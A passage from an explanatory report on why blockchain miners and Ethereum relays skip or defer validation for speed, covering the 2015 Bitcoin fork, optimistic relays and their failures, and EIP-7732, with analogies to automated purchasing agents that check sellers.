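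| | Blocks of 8 million gas | Blocks of 128 million gas |
|---|---|---|
| All blocks valid | Under +2% | +22% |
| Validation on four processors at once | +1% | +12% |
| 4% of computing power produces invalid blocks on purpose | −5% | +13.6% |

Validating transactions in parallel makes the check faster, but miners who skip it still have some advantage. Alharby and colleagues assumed that 40% of transactions conflict with others in the same block, so a miner has to run them one after another. Even with unlimited processors, validating the largest blocks would take about 1.3 seconds.

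Planting invalid blocks makes skipping validation riskier, because a miner that doesn't validate will sometimes build on one and lose its reward. The expected loss outweighs the time saved when blocks are small but not when they are large, at least if only 4% of the mining power produces invalid blocks. Careful miners also have to spend time validating the planted blocks, and Alharby and colleagues expected Ethereum to be reluctant to add that burden.

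These figures come from a simulation that overstates how profitable skipping was, because it fills every block with transactions that run programs, and simple payments are much quicker to validate. More important here, skipping is most profitable when almost every block is valid. Fines alone can't fully solve this, because if they stopped people from producing invalid blocks, miners would again have no reason to validate.

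A marketplace for purchasing agents could also plant faults by listing decoy sellers that an agent could detect with a lookup. In the earlier example with three rivals, five or six decoys per thousand listings would be enough to make checking profitable again, if buying from a decoy cost an agent as much as a real fraud.

### The Bitcoin fork of July 2015

In 2015 Bitcoin's miners were adopting a stricter rule on the format of digital signatures. Once 95% of recent blocks carried a new version number, upgraded miners were supposed to reject blocks with the old one. Bitcoin reached that threshold early on 4 July, and soon afterwards a small miner that hadn't upgraded produced an invalid block with the old version number.

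Miners with about half of the Bitcoin network's computing power were building on blocks without fully validating them, and some of those miners extended the invalid block. According to Bitcoin Wiki's *July 2015 chain forks*, BTC Nuggets mined the first block, F2Pool added four and AntPool added one. The fork lasted 100 minutes, and a second fork of three blocks followed on 5 July.

The five blocks that F2Pool and AntPool added contained no transactions except the payment to the miner. A miner that hasn't read the previous block doesn't know which transactions are already in it, but can avoid repeating one by leaving them all out. An empty block is therefore a sign that the miner may have skipped validation.

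The miners who skipped validation had signalled that they would enforce the new rule. But the signal was only a version number their software wrote into each block, whether or not the software checked anything. A reseller's assurance that its agent looks up sellers would be equally weak evidence without a record of the lookups.

Gregory Maxwell, one of the developers, wrote that nearly half of the network seemed to be mining this way. Todd (2015), in *Fork of invalid blocks due to BIP66 violations*, replied that night that a miner often receives a block's header, a short summary, before it can receive and validate the whole block. The delay was only a few seconds to tens of seconds, but Todd called it "a big deal for profitability" because margins were so low. Miners had been running custom patches that let them start from the header.

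This is competitive pressure in the strict sense, since a few seconds matter to a miner mainly because somebody else may find the next block first. As in automated trading, though, people chose speed over validation when they wrote and installed the patches, and the mining software did not make that tradeoff itself.

Several large miners lost over $50,000 in income. This must be roughly their combined loss, because each block paid 25 bitcoins, worth about $6,500, so all nine invalid blocks would have paid about $58,000.

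A loss of that size gave the miners little reason to change. If skipping validation saved a miner ten seconds per block, it would add about 1.7% to its income, since Bitcoin blocks arrive about every ten minutes. Half of the network earned about $470,000 a day, so the gain would have been about $7,800 a day, enough to make up the loss in about a week. By the break-even rule, waiting for full validation would have been more profitable only if such forks happened nearly every week.

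However, the miners could have caught the first invalid block without full validation. Its version number was in the header, which they already had, and checking it would have taken almost no time. Competition explains why they didn't wait for the transactions, but not why their patches ignored the version number. An operator that bypasses a slow check may also lose fast checks that were part of the same program.

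Skipping validation also caused problems for other people. Many simple wallets rely on miners to validate blocks, so during a fork they could show a payment as confirmed when it wasn't. Their users had to wait for 30 more blocks than usual, about five hours, before relying on a payment. Nobody managed to spend the same coins twice during the first fork.

### Acting first and checking afterwards

*Leveraging the Verifier's Dilemma to Double Spend in Bitcoin* (Cao, Decouchant and Yu, 2023) distinguishes miners who fully validate a block before mining on top of it from profit-driven miners who start as soon as they have its header. The profit-driven miners can still validate the transactions when they arrive, and abandon the block if it is faulty.

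This kind of provisional mining makes sense for the individual miner. Suppose validation takes ten seconds. If the miner spends that time trying to extend the previous block, the work is useful only if the new block turns out to be invalid. Nearly all blocks are valid, so starting on the new block is usually a better use of the time. In July 2015, a miner that started on the first invalid block and validated it within ten seconds would have wasted only those ten seconds. The miners who kept extending it for 100 minutes evidently had no later check that worked.

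A provisional miner also needs a rule for what to do if the transactions never arrive. Some of the miners that Cao and colleagues describe keep building on a series of headers without having received the rest of those blocks, while others go only one block beyond the last complete one. An attacker can exploit both kinds of miner by announcing a header and withholding the rest of the block. Skipping validation therefore makes Bitcoin easier to attack, which harms all its users, including the miners who do validate.

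If the payment service let a purchasing agent cancel within a minute, the agent could order the laptops at once, run its twenty-second lookup and cancel if the seller had a bad record. It would no longer lose the laptops to a faster rival, and it would still avoid most frauds. This method doesn't work for irreversible actions, such as deleting a database that has no backup.

### Ethereum's optimistic relays

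In 2022 Ethereum replaced mining with a system that divides time into twelve-second slots and picks one of its participants, called validators, as the proposer who adds a block in each slot. Proposers don't race each other, but most of them get their blocks from a market of specialist companies called builders, which do race each other. *PROF* (2024) puts the share of validators that use this market at 85–90%.

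Builders send their blocks and bids to a relay, an intermediary that both builders and proposers trust. An ordinary relay simulates each block to check that it is valid and pays what the builder promised. It then shows the proposer the highest bid and that block's header. The proposer signs the header before seeing the contents, and the relay then releases the full block. If the block is invalid, the network rejects it and the slot stays empty. The proposer can't sign a replacement, because Ethereum penalizes anyone who signs two blocks for the same slot.

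The simulation puts a builder at a disadvantage because new transactions keep arriving. If the simulation takes a tenth of a second, the builder has to finish its block that much earlier. A rival that can wait may include a valuable late transaction and bid more. *Time to Bribe* (2023) notes that a relay can gain an advantage by forwarding blocks without verifying them.

An optimistic relay does this openly. It accepts a bid at once and simulates the block afterwards. The terms in ultra sound relay's *Optimistic relaying*, a proposal and guide for builders, are:

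- The builder deposits up to 1 ether, Ethereum's currency, as collateral. The relay still simulates a block first if the bid is larger than the collateral can cover.
- If a builder submits one bad block, even one that doesn't win, the relay goes back to checking all its blocks first until somebody has found and fixed the cause.
- If a bad block wins and the slot stays empty, the builder has 24 hours to pay the proposer the full bid plus 0.01 ether. Otherwise the relay can pay the proposer out of the collateral.

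So the relay still checks blocks beforehand where a fault would cost the most, and a builder that causes a fault pays for most of the damage. The compensation may still fall short, because the extra 0.01 ether is meant to replace the proposer's reward from the network, which *Analyzing Missed Slot Through The Lens of Relays* puts at about 0.042 ether. Users have to wait for the next block and get no compensation. Ultra sound relay acknowledges this as a moral hazard in its proposal, since missed slots affect the whole chain.

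Competition has led almost all of ultra sound relay's builders to adopt the practice. According to the relay's *getting started*, 22 have turned it on, and "it's hard to compete without". The relay is promoting its own service, but this is an unusually plain statement that builders who insist on the prior check are at a disadvantage.

A good argument for skipping most of these simulations is that nearly all of them would check blocks that will never be used. George and Vlad report in *Introduction to Optimistic V3 Relays* that one builder typically makes about 2,650 submissions in three seconds, and the proposer will use at most one. But the relay doesn't know in advance which block will win.

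### How much time the relays save

Relays have postponed more of the work with each version:

| Relay | Receives the full block | Simulates it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Before the bid counts | Before the bid counts |
| Optimistic V1 | Before the bid counts | After the bid counts |
| Optimistic V2 | After the bid may already count | After the bid counts |
| Optimistic V3 | Usually after the proposer has signed | After receiving the block |

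*Optimistic relaying v2*, by mike, niclas and justin, found that simulating and reading blocks caused most of an ordinary relay's delay. The first version of optimistic relaying removed the delay from simulation. The second let the relay read only the header at first, which cut the reading time from about 10 milliseconds to 41 microseconds.

Differences between relays are much larger, but they also depend on how quickly each relay publishes its bids, so they don't isolate the effect of skipping the simulation. A participant in the discussion *Updated MEV-Boost relay settings* gives median delays of 1 millisecond for ultra sound and 3 for bloXroute, compared with 190 to 279 for three other relays. Another relay, Titan, appeared to take more than 300 milliseconds, apparently because its fastest feed wasn't public.

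The later versions save time at a higher risk. A block that a V1 relay fails to simulate is probably valid anyway, but if a V2 relay never receives the full block and its header wins, the slot is certain to stay empty. To limit this risk, mike and colleagues suggest accepting such bids only from builders with a reliable record and only early in the slot. A V3 relay depends on the builder's computers responding when the relay asks for the block. Aestus' *Optimistic Submissions* says its relay accepts only V1 submissions, and only from builders with collateral and no recent failed bids.

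### When the later check fails

The first recorded accident happened on 27 September 2022, before relays began to ask for collateral, when an experimental bloXroute builder produced faulty blocks. The company's relay wasn't simulating blocks from its own builders, so it passed them on, and proposers missed 15 slots in just under five hours. bloXroute paid the proposers what it had promised, and three days later its relays were simulating every block again (bloXroute, 2022). The company seems to have skipped the check because it trusted its own software, and its account doesn't mention speed.

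In a later accident, on Friday 28 November, apparently in 2025, the program that simulates blocks for Gattaca's optimistic relay became overloaded and stopped responding. The relay removed a builder's optimistic status only when a simulation found a fault, not when one failed to finish. It therefore kept accepting invalid blocks from one builder, and proposers missed slots. Gattaca says all affected validators have received refunds.

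The relay had treated a missing result as a pass. A purchasing agent would make the same mistake if it bought provisionally and let the payment go through after its lookup timed out. Checks are most likely to time out when the system is busiest, which may be when rivals are most active. Cancelling the purchase whenever the result is late would be safer, though it would lose some good deals.

Such accidents don't seem to have been common enough to show up in overall results. *Analyzing Missed Slot Through The Lens of Relays* covers 30 days in November and December 2023. When ultra sound was the only relay to broadcast a block, 0.16% of slots stayed empty, compared with 0.22% for Flashbots, one of the three slower relays in the comparison above. The difference could be chance. Slow connections and late proposers also cause empty slots, and the analysis doesn't separate them from invalid blocks,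 so it can't show that optimistic relaying is harmless.

### Giving validators more time

Ethereum's developers plan to give all validators more time to validate transactions. The main proposal, EIP-7732 by D'Amato, Flaig and colleagues (2024), separates the validation of a block's transactions from the faster process by which the network agrees on blocks. *EPBS*, a plan for putting it into practice, says validators could have up to nine seconds to run the transactions. A validator would fall behind only if it needed longer, which would remove most of the reason to skip the check.

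The change hasn't reached Ethereum's main network. It is part of an upgrade called Glamsterdam, which was due on a test network on 26 October 2026 but was postponed, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol Announcements* (2026). EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026) gives the new test date as 15 December and reports no date yet for the main network.

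Developers may use some of the extra time for larger blocks. EconoTimes reports that the limit per block could rise from 60 million gas to as much as 200 million, which is more than the largest blocks Alharby and colleagues simulated. The percentages from those simulations no longer apply, because Ethereum now has no miners and its software has changed, but larger blocks would still take longer to validate on the same computer.

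The proposal also makes collateral part of Ethereum's own rules by requiring builders to lock up a stake. Sigma Prime's *The case against EIP-7732 for Glamsterdam* accepts that this makes builders more accountable, but objects that it makes it harder to enter a market that a few companies already dominate. The upgrade may not end the use of optimistic relays. *Glamsterdam's Hidden Gem*, which supports the upgrade, concedes that no design can eliminate the incentive to trade through relays outside the official system. Builders would still compete over late transactions there, and a relay that simulated every block first would still be slower than one that didn't.
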